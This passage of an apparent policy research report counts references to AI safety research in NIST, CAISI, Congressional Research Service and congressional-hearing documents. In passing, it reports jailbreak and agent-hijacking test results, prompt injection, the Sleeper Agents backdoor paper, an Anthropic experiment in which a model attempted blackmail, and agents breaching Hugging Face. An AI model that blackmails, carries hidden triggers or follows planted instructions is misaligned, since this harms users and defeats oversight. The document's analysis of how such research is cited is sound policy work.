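That wording is more surprising given what NIST was reportedly telling its partners at the time. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in WIRED's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* that NIST had sent a revised agreement to members of the institute's research consortium. The revision removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

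If the report is right, NIST removed "AI safety" from an agreement in the same month that it added "safety" to the opening of a technical publication. The two decisions probably involved different people. An agreement with partners states what an agency's leaders want from future work, while a taxonomy at the end of a long editorial process mostly reflects work already done. The agreement is evidence of a change in priorities, but it doesn't show which papers NIST stopped citing.

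In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* gave NIST a more specific instruction to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". "References" here means mentions of these subjects, not citations.

Carrying out this instruction might not change the framework's few sources. The framework has a set of outcomes on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility that could be removed. But the framework cites no safety research, so removing that text cannot reduce the share of its sources that are safety research.

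The generative AI profile would be more affected if NIST extended the instruction to it. Three of the 21 safety references in its risk descriptions are about bias. Without them, the broad share would fall from 21 in 67 (31 per cent) to 18 in 64 (28 per cent), and the narrow count would stay at three. Cutting sources on misinformation could raise the broad share again, because most of them do not count as safety research. If an editor removed the three bias references and ten misinformation sources that are not safety research, the broad share would be 18 in 54 (33 per cent), higher than before any cuts.

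The same Action Plan also calls for investment in technical safety research on interpretability, control and robustness, and proposes a programme led by DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. So the White House was asking NIST to drop some subjects that many people associate with responsible AI while backing work close to the centre of AI safety. Under the broad rule, the effects of these two policies on the count could cancel out. Under the narrow rule, the support for safety research could raise the count if agencies funded the work and then cited it.

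NIST's web page still showed the AI RMF as under revision in June 2026, so there was no new reference list to count.

### What the centre has published since

AISI and CAISI have mostly published tests, guidance and requests for comment, which don't compare well with a long technical survey. A CAISI test report can be fairly compared with an earlier AISI test report, such as those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 from late 2024.

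CAISI's best-known report under its new name evaluates models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. NIST announced it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). The centre compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with partners. In security tests using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

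These tests check for weak safeguards, so the report is technical safety work by the definition used here, even though the centre no longer has "safety" in its name. The comparison between countries is open to question. A result from one jailbreaking technique may not hold for others, and CAISI had a political reason to look hard at Chinese models, since the Commerce Department had told it to evaluate foreign systems.

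A report like this draws mainly on benchmarks and the centre's own tests, so counting its references would show little about how much safety research the staff had read. But the benchmarks can come from that research. AISI's staff used AgentDojo for their January 2025 work on hijacked agents, and Vassilev and colleagues added the same test environment to AI 100-2 two months later. A coder should record a source like this as a method.

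The closest match for NIST AI 800-2, the draft guidance on benchmark evaluations of language models, is the appendix on measurement in the second misuse-risk draft. However, AI 800-2 covers benchmarks of any ability, while the misuse-risk draft covers only dangerous abilities. General benchmarks do not count as safety work, so AI 800-2 could have a low share of safety references simply because it is about testing in general.

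CAISI issued a request for information on the security of AI agents in January 2026. Agencies use such requests to ask outsiders for evidence, so the research is more likely to appear in the replies than in the request. It would be wrong to count a reply as a NIST reference.

The Associated Press reported that the centre had no new published research, so there is little to compare from after January 2025. If a body publishes nothing in a period, the share of its references that are to safety research is undefined, because the total number of references is zero. A chart showing this share as 0 per cent would make a lack of publications look like a decision to stop citing safety research.

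The federal measures of autumn 2026 do not fill the gap. The new term for AI and the centre's new name did not change the centre's task. According to the Associated Press, its officials report informally to the White House, which may matter more in practice but changes the centre's supervision rather than its formal remit. NIST's October practices for incidents with AI agents show that the agency was still addressing systems that bypass their operators' controls.

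### Testing the rival explanations

Two NIST documents can differ for several reasons, most of them unrelated to who is president. A reader can test each explanation by checking what else should be true if it is correct.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Change of policy | Safety references and safety vocabulary both fall after January 2025 |
| Publication already in progress | The newest sources date from before January 2025 |
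| Growth of the literature | Most additions are recent papers |
| Change of staff | Additions match the fields of new authors, and losses match those of people who left |
| Document type | Shares differ more between kinds of document than between editions |
| Small counts | A few different decisions could reverse the result |

The simple version of the policy explanation does not fit AI 100-2. Between the two editions, narrow safety references rose from two to seven, the broad share stayed at 80 per cent, and NIST added the word "safety" to the summary. Nothing in either edition suggests that NIST would have added more under another president, though it might have.

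The reason may be that Vassilev and colleagues chose most of their sources for the 2025 edition before the election, and nearly all of them before the inauguration. Nothing in the compared part of the 2025 list was published after August 2024, which left a gap of seven months before the edition came out. Three web sources have access dates in August 2024, and one news story has a retrieval date in December. By contrast, the first edition, which NIST approved on 2 January 2024, includes papers from December 2023.

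The document is therefore weak evidence of the new administration's preferences. Officials allowed its publication in March 2025 with *Sleeper Agents* in the reference list, when they could have delayed it or asked for changes. But accepting a finished list is different from choosing to cite such work. A third edition with sources from 2025 and 2026 would be much better evidence.

Growth of the literature explains many of the additions. Of the 33 new works, 23 are dated 2024, and only three of those had appeared as preprints before the first edition came out, so NIST could not have cited the other 20 in that edition. But growth does not explain two of the five additions under the narrow rule. *BadLlama* had appeared as a preprint in late 2023 and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, so both were available for the first edition.

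The new authors could explain the added references to safety research. Hamin and Davies came from government institutes set up to test advanced models, so they probably knew the safety research literature. Vassilev and colleagues also thank other staff from both institutes for helping with the update. This explanation fits the additions well, but the authors state that they contributed equally and do not say who suggested which source. If people who know the safety literature leave the agency, later documents may cite less of it even without an instruction to cut references.

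Document type has the clearest effect on the share of outside sources that are safety research. Under the broad rule, that share is zero in the AI RMF, about a third in the generative AI profile and the misuse-risk drafts, and four-fifths in the compared part of AI 100-2. NIST published all of these under Biden except the 2025 edition of AI 100-2. The largest difference between two versions of the same document is four percentage points. Comparing AI 100-2 from 2024 with a short CAISI announcement from 2025 would show a collapse in safety references caused entirely by the choice of documents.

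That leaves the size of the numbers. Seven works from outside government in the compared stretch meet the narrow rule, and five of them are new. The two editions together have 157 outside works that bear on this question: 125 from 2024 and 32 additions. If the seven had fallen among the 157 at random, the chance of finding at least five among the additions would be

P = [C(32,5) × C(125,2) + C(32,6) × C(125,1) + C(32,7)] / C(157,7) ≈ 0.004,

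where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That is about 1 in 240.

A coder with a looser standard might also count three older works on red-teaming and safer chatbots, and one new tool for detecting harmful prompts, as narrow references. Six of the 11 narrow references would then be new, and the probability of getting this result by chance would be about 1 in 100. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the calculation assumes that the codes are right and that the references in this part of the alphabet are typical. The broad share did not change.

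## Tracing reports by the Congressional Research Service and other federal bodies

NIST's staff work under the president, so if their references changed after January 2025, a reader might suspect that the administration had ordered the change. Reports by the Congressional Research Service (CRS) are a useful comparison because its analysts work only for Congress.

CRS reports cite much less safety research than NIST guidance does. Three CRS publications on AI from 2023 and 2025 contain 101 references to sources outside government, none of them to technical safety research under either the narrow or the broad rule. CRS tells Congress about jailbreaks, biological weapons and the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims, but its analysts mostly draw on news stories, company web pages, testimony and NIST guidance, and seldom on the research itself.

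### Finding the reports and their versions

CRS publishes its reports on Congress.gov, where anyone can search them by subject. The quickest place to start is *Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which lists CRS's AI products. The 20 November 2026 edition has 75 products under 12 headings, counting a video and its podcast version as one.

None of the headings is about AI safety, so the relevant products are scattered. A guide to an executive order on advanced AI (IF13268) is in the general overview, a brief on biosecurity (IF13269) is under biological sciences, and one on AI agents and cyber attacks (IF13151) is under defence. The prefix "R" means a full report, usually with footnotes, and "IF" means In Focus, a brief of about two pages.

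The list is a guide to current products rather than an archive. The 2023 overview of AI, R47644, appeared in the November 2024 list (Congressional Research Service, 2024) and the February 2025 list (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but was gone by November 2026. By then the list's own number had also changed, from IN12458 to R48909.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) list *Selected Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Focused CRS Products* (2026) can grow quickly. In April 2026, its overview section opened with a video on current issues in AI. Seven months later, eight other entries came before that video. CRS leaves out products that discuss AI only briefly, so a subject search is still necessary. That search should include subjects other than AI, because the archive record for R47644, CRS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has three subject tags (intelligence and national security,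 national defense, and science and technology policy) and none for AI.

CRS updates its reports under the same number. Harris and Jaikaran's summary of Biden's executive order had reached version 8 by 3 April 2024, about five months after he signed it. According to a library record for the report, the CRS website gives access to all versions. The independent archive EveryCRSReport.com also keeps dated copies, each with a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the file.

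A citation of a CRS brief should give its number and version, because neither the date nor the title reliably identifies a version. Versions 1 and 2 of IF12426, the brief on generative AI, are both dated 9 June 2023, and CRS later changed the end of the title from "Questions for Congress" to "Considerations for Congress". The number and version appear together at the end of the brief.

Press coverage can also make CRS reports harder to date. MeriTalk, a trade news site, described a CRS report on the government's disputes with the AI company Anthropic as "released July 31". This was probably an update, since copies of a CRS brief on the same subject, IF13217, were already circulating that May and June.

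### What the notes contain

The count includes two full reports, Harris's overview *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also includes the 2023 and 2025 versions of the Congressional Research Service's brief, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

| CRS product | Date | Notes or links | Outside sources | Technical safety work |
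|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF12426, version 2 | 9 June 2023 | None | 0 | 0 |
| R47644 | 4 August 2023 | 63 footnotes | 31 | 0 |
| IF12426, version 5 | 2 April 2025 | 27 linked sources | 22 | 0 |
| R48555 | 4 June 2025 | 170 footnotes | 48 | 0 |

The footnotes far outnumber the outside sources because many cite laws, agencies and other CRS products, or explain a term. Testimony from an outside witness counts here as an outside source. Translations of Chinese government plans and the National Conference of State Legislatures count as government sources.

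One person coded the references, mostly from their titles and the passages that cite them. A more generous coder might count up to five of the 101 outside references as safety research: a long Stanford survey of foundation models, OpenAI's page on GPT-4, two IBM explainers on attacks, and a paper on regulating advanced AI. The safety share would then be about 5 per cent, still far below the 31 per cent in the risk descriptions of NIST's generative AI profile.

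The 48 outside sources in R48555 include eight news items, seven pieces by law firms or consultancies, and many think-tank essays, a reasonable mix for a report that compares the laws of several countries. The 31 in R47644 are similar and include several news stories about chatbots in schools and AI in hospitals. The most technical of these is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models.

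As in the second misuse-risk draft, note numbers can run into the text when someone copies it. The official PDF of CRS report R48555 appears to give a date of "May 20255", which is May 2025 followed by note number 5. Date errors in the notes can also make one source look like two. Note 4 dates an OECD press release to 3 May 2024, and note 125 dates a release with the same title to 5 March, apparently with the day and month swapped. The OECD counts as government here, so this error doesn't affect the safety share, but the same error in a research citation would.

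### How safety ideas arrive second-hand

In R48555, the CRS analyst Laurie Harris tells Congress that making AI systems follow human goals and values remains a technical challenge and a subject of ongoing research. This is about as close as she comes to describing alignment research, and she cites an article on the World Economic Forum's website for it (note 13). Later she mentions experts' fears of a "race to the bottom", in which companies build unsafe systems in their hurry. There she cites an Axios newsletter about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (note 169).

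Both sources support her claims, which are only that the challenge exists and that experts have given warnings. But a congressional aide would learn little from either note about how or how often alignment fails.

In the national security passage of the 2023 overview, Harris quotes a warning that AI systems pose "grave security challenges", including new cyber weapons and advanced biological weapons. The words come from written testimony that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, gave for a hearing, but Harris identifies him only in note 39. A reader who skips the notes could mistake one witness's judgement for a finding by CRS or the intelligence agencies.

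The 2025 version of the generative AI brief covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, and CRS links to IBM explainers for both. The explainers are clear enough for a general reader, but IBM sells AI and security products, and a company explainer is weaker evidence than a published experiment.

Harris also writes there that researchers found in January 2024 that legal mistakes by language models were "pervasive". She doesn't name the researchers or, it seems, link to their study. The nearest link in the PDF leads to a page of NIST's generative AI profile, so a reader who wants the study would have to search that document or look for it elsewhere.

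In such cases, researchers should record the source that CRS cited and code it as a news story, an explainer, testimony or government guidance. If they can identify the original study, they should list it in a separate column with the route that leads to it, and leave it out of the count. A foundation whose grantee appears in NIST's profile should not add CRS to its list just because the brief links to the profile, since that would credit CRS with choosing a paper that its analyst may never have seen.

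*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, is the only research on governing advanced AI that R48555 cites directly. It proposes safety standards and ways to enforce them, which makes it a policy argument rather than technical safety work, though it is a borderline case. Biden's order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Harris cites the paper only as evidence that this was more than any existing model had used. The paper can support that claim, but it isn't an assessment of the order because it came out almost four months earlier.

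### What the duty of balance does to the sources

CRS describes itself in its standard disclaimer as "nonpartisan shared staff", so its analysts have to be fair to both parties, which affects the kind of source they need.

In R48555, Harris describes the views of people who want broad federal regulation and of those who oppose it, and adds that some analysts think the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one. CRS cites the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and an essay published by the Brookings Institution for the opponents' views. It cites an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies for the idea that good regulation could help innovation. These sources are evidence that someone holds a view, whether or not the view is right. A think-tank essay serves this purpose well, unlike an experiment on jailbreaks, which takes no side on regulation.

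This method is weak when the disagreement depends partly on facts. Harris reports that supporters of regulation worry about systems that "might function dangerously or unpredictably". The next note cites a definition of safety from the International Organization for Standardization, taken from the same vocabulary standard that NIST used in the AI RMF. No note cites a test of whether systems behave this way, although by June 2025 there was plenty of evidence to cite, including the fine-tuning experiments by Qi and colleagues. A member of Congress who read only this passage would learn that people disagree about the danger, but not what researchers had measured.

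CRS can fairly be defended for not citing safety experiments here. The report compares ways of regulating AI, and readers can understand how British law differs from European law without a jailbreak experiment. An analyst who cited one alarming experiment could also seem to be arguing for regulation, and CRS is useful only while both parties trust it.

But CRS can balance opinions without leaving out measurements. In the same report, Harris gives figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, on how much computing power companies have used to train their models. She offers no opposing view, and no reader would expect one. She could have reported a well-replicated test of safeguards in the same way. The duty of balance therefore better explains why CRS cites so many think-tank essays than why it cites no experiments.

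Caution about unreviewed work may be part of the reason. Harris labels the paper by Anderljung and colleagues "non-peer reviewed", the only one of the 48 outside sources labeled this way. He may have left the newsletters and law-firm pages unlabeled because readers would not mistake them for reviewed research. Much safety research first appears as preprints, so an analyst who is wary of them has fewer papers to choose from. She may then cite a news story on the same subject, although it has not been peer reviewed either.

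### Two findings that changed in the retelling

#### Abilities that nobody expected

In the June 2023 version of the CRS generative AI brief, Harris wrote that models had a "capability overhang", meaning hidden abilities that developers and users had not anticipated and that were emerging as models grew. Two months later, in the overview, she used the term for hidden abilities that researchers "have not uncovered or thought to test for yet". She gave no source in either place.

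In the June version, a larger model can do things that a smaller one could not, whereas in the August version, a model may already have an ability that tests have missed. The August claim is more worrying for safety because a developer could release a model believing it had no dangerous abilities. Harris was also more careful in August, writing that this was what the phenomenon "has been called".

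By April 2025, CRS had replaced the term with "emergent abilities", dropped the word "hidden", and added a citation to a March 2023 article in *Quanta Magazine*. The article predates both unsourced versions, so the new citation doesn't reflect new evidence.

The claim had returned to roughly what it was in June 2023, with a popular science article cited to support it. A count of references alone would show an improvement, even though the brief had dropped the point about tests. That point bears directly on a question the brief still raises for Congress, whether companies' tests of their own models are adequate.

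#### Weaknesses in every system tested

The second finding comes from the AI Security Institute, the British government's counterpart to the American centre at NIST. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute wrote that safeguards on advanced models were improving, but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

The Congressional Research Service brief *Federal Government and Anthropic* (IF13217) cites this work directly and reports both halves of the finding. Of the CRS passages discussed here, it comes closest to using safety research as NIST does. It still would not count toward a safety share, because the institute is a government body, so a coder should list it separately, as with AISI's own tests.

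In the May 2026 copy of the brief, CRS dated the British report to December 2024 and introduced it as one of "some studies" that described the potential limitations of advanced models. In the June copy, CRS changed the date to December 2025 and added the phrase "particularly regarding safety risks" to its introduction of the report.

A reader could have caught the wrong date by checking another CRS report, R48555. Harris notes there that the British institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. It was called the AI Safety Institute before then, so it could not have published anything under its present name in December 2024.

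The added phrase matters more than the date. The passage comes after Anthropic's argument that current models aren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. Safeguard tests don't address that argument, because they measure whether someone can get a model to do what its developer has forbidden, and a weapon that is impossible to jailbreak could still pick the wrong target. With the added phrase, the brief presents the British result as evidence about safety risks in general, which is a better use of it. The brief still mentions "some studies" but describes only one.

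Both copies have the same product number, so a reader needs a saved copy of each to see the change.

### Three reports written under other rules

Reports by other federal bodies cover many of the same topics as Congressional Research Service (CRS) reports, but for different purposes. The share of references to safety research in CRS reports can't be used as an estimate for the other bodies' reports, and the differences between the bodies affect how to count references.

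The Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes both audits and technology assessments, and a search for its work on generative AI returns both. Its October 2024 technology assessment covers how companies train and deploy generative models. GAO (2025), dated 29 July 2025 and addressed to Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey, is a separate report. The assessment is the better place to look for safety research because it is about the technology, while an audit of how agencies manage AI would naturally rely on the agencies' own records.

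Unlike CRS reports, GAO reports also make recommendations, though agencies can be slow to act on them. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies in December 2023 on federal AI requirements, and CRS found that 31 were still open in May 2025. A study cited in a GAO report may support a recommendation, while in a CRS report it would support an option that Congress "might consider".

The House task force report of December 2024 is a political document. The task force's 24 members, drawn from both parties, held hearings and roundtables before publishing 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Their principles included asking whether a problem is new to AI and leaving regulation to the bodies that already oversee each sector. A coder should count the report's references chapter by chapter, because a chapter on civil rights will draw on different research from one on national security,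 and a single share for the whole report would hide this.

Both parties had to accept the text, so a safety study cited in support of a recommendation would have been acceptable to people with very different views on regulation. The absence of such a citation would show less, since the members might simply have failed to agree on a passage.

Comments on such a report are easy to confuse with its sources. Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* quotes Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist at the University of New Haven, who praised the task force for balancing AI's economic potential against "legitimate safety concerns". Behzadan co-wrote one of the jailbreak papers that AISI cited in its second misuse-risk draft the following month, but his praise isn't evidence that the task force used his work.

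The third report, published by the Commerce Department in July 2024, covers AI models whose weights anyone can download. Biden had asked for it in Executive Order 14110, and the department advised the government to monitor the risks of such models instead of restricting them straight away. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, so the danger depends on how easily they can remove its safeguards and on what the model can then do that a search engine can't. These are partly experimental questions, so a report on this subject needs technical safety research more than a general briefing for Congress does. A high share of safety research among its references would therefore be weak evidence of the department's attitude to the field.

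It also belongs with the NIST documents in any comparison over time, since it comes from the executive branch, while the House, GAO and CRS reports come from the legislative branch.

### Whether CRS's references changed after January 2025

The two versions of the generative AI brief are the best pair for a test because they have the same number, format and author. The 2023 version has no references and the 2025 version has 22 to outside sources, mostly because Harris started adding links. Retention, the share of old references that survive, can't be calculated because the 2023 version had none.

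The April 2025 version has a paragraph on safety and security risks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, that Harris added after the June 2023 version. It also mentions concerns about user data held by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, which suggests that she was still working on the paragraph in early 2025. Versions 3 and 4 would show whether she added the sentences on jailbreaks before or after the change of president.

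CRS published more about weak safeguards under Trump than it had in the first version under Biden. It also still had its links to NIST's generative AI profile ten weeks after Trump revoked the order that led to the profile.

The two full reports overlap less. Of the 31 outside sources in the 2023 overview, five appear again in the 2025 report, R48555, and all five concern regulation or how the European Union works. Matheny's warning about weapons is not among them. R48555 mentions the danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons mainly in a summary of a California bill that the governor had vetoed. The report is about regulation, and CRS has a separate brief on AI and biosecurity, so this limited coverage doesn't necessarily mean CRS has retreated from the subject.

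Neither full report cites any technical safety work, so a fall was impossible. Some arithmetic shows how little the zeros can reveal about a small change. If each outside reference had a chance p of being safety research, the chance of finding none among n references would be

P(none) = (1 − p)^n.

For the 31 sources of 2023 and a true rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives 0.95^31 ≈ 0.20, so an analyst who normally cited safety research at that rate would cite none in about one report in five. The count therefore can't rule out a drop from a low rate to zero. At the 31 per cent rate of NIST's generative AI profile, the chance of finding none would be 0.69^31, or about 1 in 100,000, which rules out CRS citing safety research as often as the profile does. The formula treats references as independent, which they aren't, but the gap is too wide for this to change the conclusion.

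Other signs suggest the change of president had little direct effect on how CRS writes. In R48555, Harris reports that the government's focus "appears to be shifting" from safety towards security, and that NIST had reportedly removed "AI safety" from an agreement with its research partners. She describes both changes as the administration's choices, and lists safety, security and innovation as approaches Congress could take or combine. She also mentions a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The report came out on 4 June 2025, the day after the Commerce Secretary announced he was renaming the institute, and still uses the old name.

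The September 2026 order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" doesn't seem to have affected CRS either. The list of products that CRS updated that November, almost two months after Trump signed the order, is still called "Artificial Intelligence".

Much of this continuity comes from one analyst, Harris, who wrote both full reports and the generative AI brief and is the first named author of the brief on Anthropic. The counts may reflect her habits as much as CRS practice. Products by other analysts would be a better test, especially Todd Kuiken's on biosecurity and the brief by Catherine Theohary and Kelley Sayler on AI agents and cyber attacks. Those subjects are closer to dangerous-capability research, so a report on them with no technical sources would be more surprising than a report on regulation with none.

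The president can still affect what CRS cites by changing what agencies publish. Harris and her colleagues used British test results in the 2026 brief. They may have thought the British report was the best source, but the American centre had largely stopped publishing its own results, so they had few recent American ones to choose from.

Another order could further limit what the Congressional Research Service (CRS) can cite. According to the CRS guide to Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency and other bodies had until 1 August 2026 to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI. They also had to set up a voluntary framework for access to advanced models before release. If the most informative federal tests are secret, CRS can't cite their results in a public report.

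## Tracing congressional hearing records

CRS analysts seldom cite safety research, so members of Congress are more likely to hear about it from witnesses. In written statements for one Senate hearing in July 2023, three witnesses cited 77 sources outside government. Thirteen of these (17 per cent) are technical safety work under the broad rule, compared with none of the 101 outside sources in the CRS publications.

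But eight of the 13 are by one of the three witnesses or his company. A hearing record mostly shows which research the invited witnesses wanted Congress to know about.

### The parts of a record

Witnesses usually give a few minutes of spoken remarks and submit a longer written statement, which contains most of the references. Senate committees post these statements on the hearing's web page. For example, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) page has a separate link for each witness. House committees post theirs at docs.house.gov, where "Wstate" in a file name means a written statement and "QFR" means answers to questions for the record.

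Members and outside groups can also add documents to the hearing record. At the July 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley submitted a *Wall Street Journal* article about the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT had taken on workers. The index of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow*, from September 2025, lists Representative Burlison's submission of a Google article about a coding agent. The appendix to a U.S. Senate hearing that month with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, includes letters and statements from several industry groups. Submitted documents should be counted separately, with the submitter's name, because the witnesses may never have seen them.

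Written answers come last and are the easiest part to miss. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to a House committee on 25 June 2025 and answered a follow-up question on military AI 11 weeks later, on 10 September, in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025). Senate volumes often print such answers, and one (U.S. Senate, 2025) indexes them by witness and senator. The House volume with the Google article is less helpful, with only a note that the answers "may be available upon request".

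The official volume can take anything from a few months to well over a year. These three hearings took place within two months of each other in 2023:

| Hearing | Year on the title page | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023), 19 September | 2023 | Under 4 months |
| Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), 25 July | 2024 | At least 5 months |
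| Senate Commerce Committee (2025), 12 September | 2025 | At least 15 months |

Unofficial transcripts appear much sooner than official ones. Hendrix (2023) published *Transcript*, a lightly edited text of the July hearing, four days after the hearing. It is good enough for finding a remark, but quotations should be checked against the official text or the video.

### What a transcript search misses

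In their opening remarks on 25 July 2023, the three witnesses named no research papers on AI safety, so a search of those remarks for the titles of the 13 safety works finds none. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned three of the company's lines of research without giving titles. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quoted a 1951 warning by Alan Turing. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, cited no research.

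A text search of the whole official volume misses the written statements, which appear from page 40 onwards as images. In the text edition, the publisher replaced them with a notice that the graphics are not available. In the transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's 2025 hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a bracketed line marks where the first witness's statement belongs.

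Searches of the separate statements can also miss references. Software that extracts the text of Russell's PDF can drop the letter pair "ti", in which case a search for "artificial" or "existential" will fail. Bengio cited his sources through hyperlinks, and most of the extracted URLs don't contain titles.

Some spoken references can't be traced. Near the end of the July hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled Amodei mentioning a company that had used graduate students to test its model for biological dangers. Amodei replied that he did not want to call out any companies. With no company or study named, a coder should record the remark as unresolved.

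### Six hearings

| Date | Committee | Chair's party | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Democratic | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| 25 July 2023 | Same subcommittee | Democratic | Amodei, Bengio, Russell |
| 17 September 2024 | Same subcommittee | Democratic | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (California Initiative for Technology and Democracy) |
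| 25 June 2025 | House China committee | Republican | Thomas Mahnken (defence think tank), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Clark |
| 16 April 2026 | House China committee | Republican | Kyle Chan (Brookings Institution), Dmitri Alperovitch (Silverado Policy Accelerator), Yusuf Mahmood (America First Policy Institute) |
| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security subcommittee | Republican | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Jack Cable (Corridor), Matthew Guariglia (policy analyst) |

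Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023) confirms the date of the first hearing. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) lists the witnesses for the third hearing, Carson's *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* lists those for the April 2026 hearing, and Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026) lists those for the June 2026 hearing.

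The last hearing took place about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so its testimony can't cover that breach. Anyone extending the trace should look for hearings on the breach first, since committees investigate events of this kind.

The reference counts below cover the three written statements from July 2023 and Clark's from June 2025. The other four hearings help show who was invited and what Congress wanted to discuss.

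### Counting the written statements

| Statement | Outside sources in notes and links | Safety, broad rule | Safety, narrow rule | Safety studies described without a note or link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Bengio, July 2023 | 23 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Russell, July 2023 | 48 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Clark, June 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three sources, including two safety works, appear in two of the July statements. Counting each source once, the hearing has 77 outside sources, of which 13 are safety references under the broad rule and 4 (5 per cent) under the narrow one.

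One coder assigned these codes. The hardest works to code were those that argue about or classify dangers without measuring them, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's own *Human Compatible*. Counting eight of these would give 21 of 77, or 27 per cent.

#### Amodei: links to one subject, a warning about another

All five safety works cited in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (Amodei, 2023) are Anthropic's. They cover constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles), red-teaming, interpretability, getting models to correct their own biases, and using models to write tests of other models' behaviour. Amodei mentions them mainly to show what his company does, so most are background reading.

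Amodei's most serious warning, about biology, has no link. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether AI systems could supply the specialist knowledge needed for a biological attack. He reports that the systems could fill in some of the missing steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolates that they might fill in all of them in two to three years.

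He doesn't give the number of testers, the tasks, the scores or a comparison group, and offers senators more detail in a private briefing. The secrecy is reasonable, since a full account could help an attacker, but readers of the public record can't check the study behind his call for urgent action. The only source he links in that passage is earlier testimony by Jason Matheny of RAND, whose testimony CRS also quoted. It shows that another expert was worried, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's results.

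#### Russell and Bengio: one study, two descriptions

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) has 44 footnotes, many of them to news stories, books and the history of AI. Russell uses most of the six safety works he cites as evidence that AI systems fail or can be misused. One is a study from his own group on programs that play the board game Go. The programs were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, yet an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. Russell cites both a news story and the conference paper for this result.

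On biosecurity, Russell and Bengio both cite *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), a study by Soice and colleagues that describes an exercise with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Russell quotes the researchers as saying that in one hour "the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens". The chatbots also explained how to make the pathogens from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders.

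*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) describes the study as non-experts coaxing GPT-4 into giving advice on how to "design pandemic-grade pathogens". The quoted passage, however, refers to chatbots in general, and it describes them suggesting pathogens and explaining how to produce them, not designing new ones.

Neither witness says whether the students could have found the same information with a search engine. The RAND experiment that NIST cited, done after the hearing, had a comparison group to check this, so it is a better test of how much a model helps.

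Russell also quotes a paper by Urbina and colleagues on a drug-discovery system that proposed toxic molecules. His quotation, shortened with several ellipses, overstates the finding, which is still alarming. It reads as if the system produced 40,000 molecules that were all predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. In the paper, 40,000 molecules met the researchers' scoring threshold, including known agents such as VX, and the prediction of higher toxicity refers to new molecules.

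Russell and Amodei disagree about constitutional AI, one of Anthropic's methods, and a count of citations would not show this. Amodei says Anthropic used it to make its models less likely to answer dangerous questions about biology. Russell calls such methods "highly porous" and compares them to a nuclear reactor that constantly leaks. He warns that when a model ranks its own answers, nothing guarantees that its rankings match human judgement.

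#### Clark: research without footnotes

*Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) describes three pieces of Anthropic's safety research in its text: an experiment in which a model attempted blackmail, the *Sleeper Agents* paper, and tests of DeepSeek's models. Its only footnote is to an article on semiconductor manufacturing, so a count of only notes and links would show Anthropic's safety references falling from five in 2023 to none in 2025.

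The DeepSeek tests take up more than a page. Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions on biological weapons to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 model, which refused to answer 4 (17 per cent). Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark presents this as evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards are weaker, and the later CAISI tests support that conclusion.

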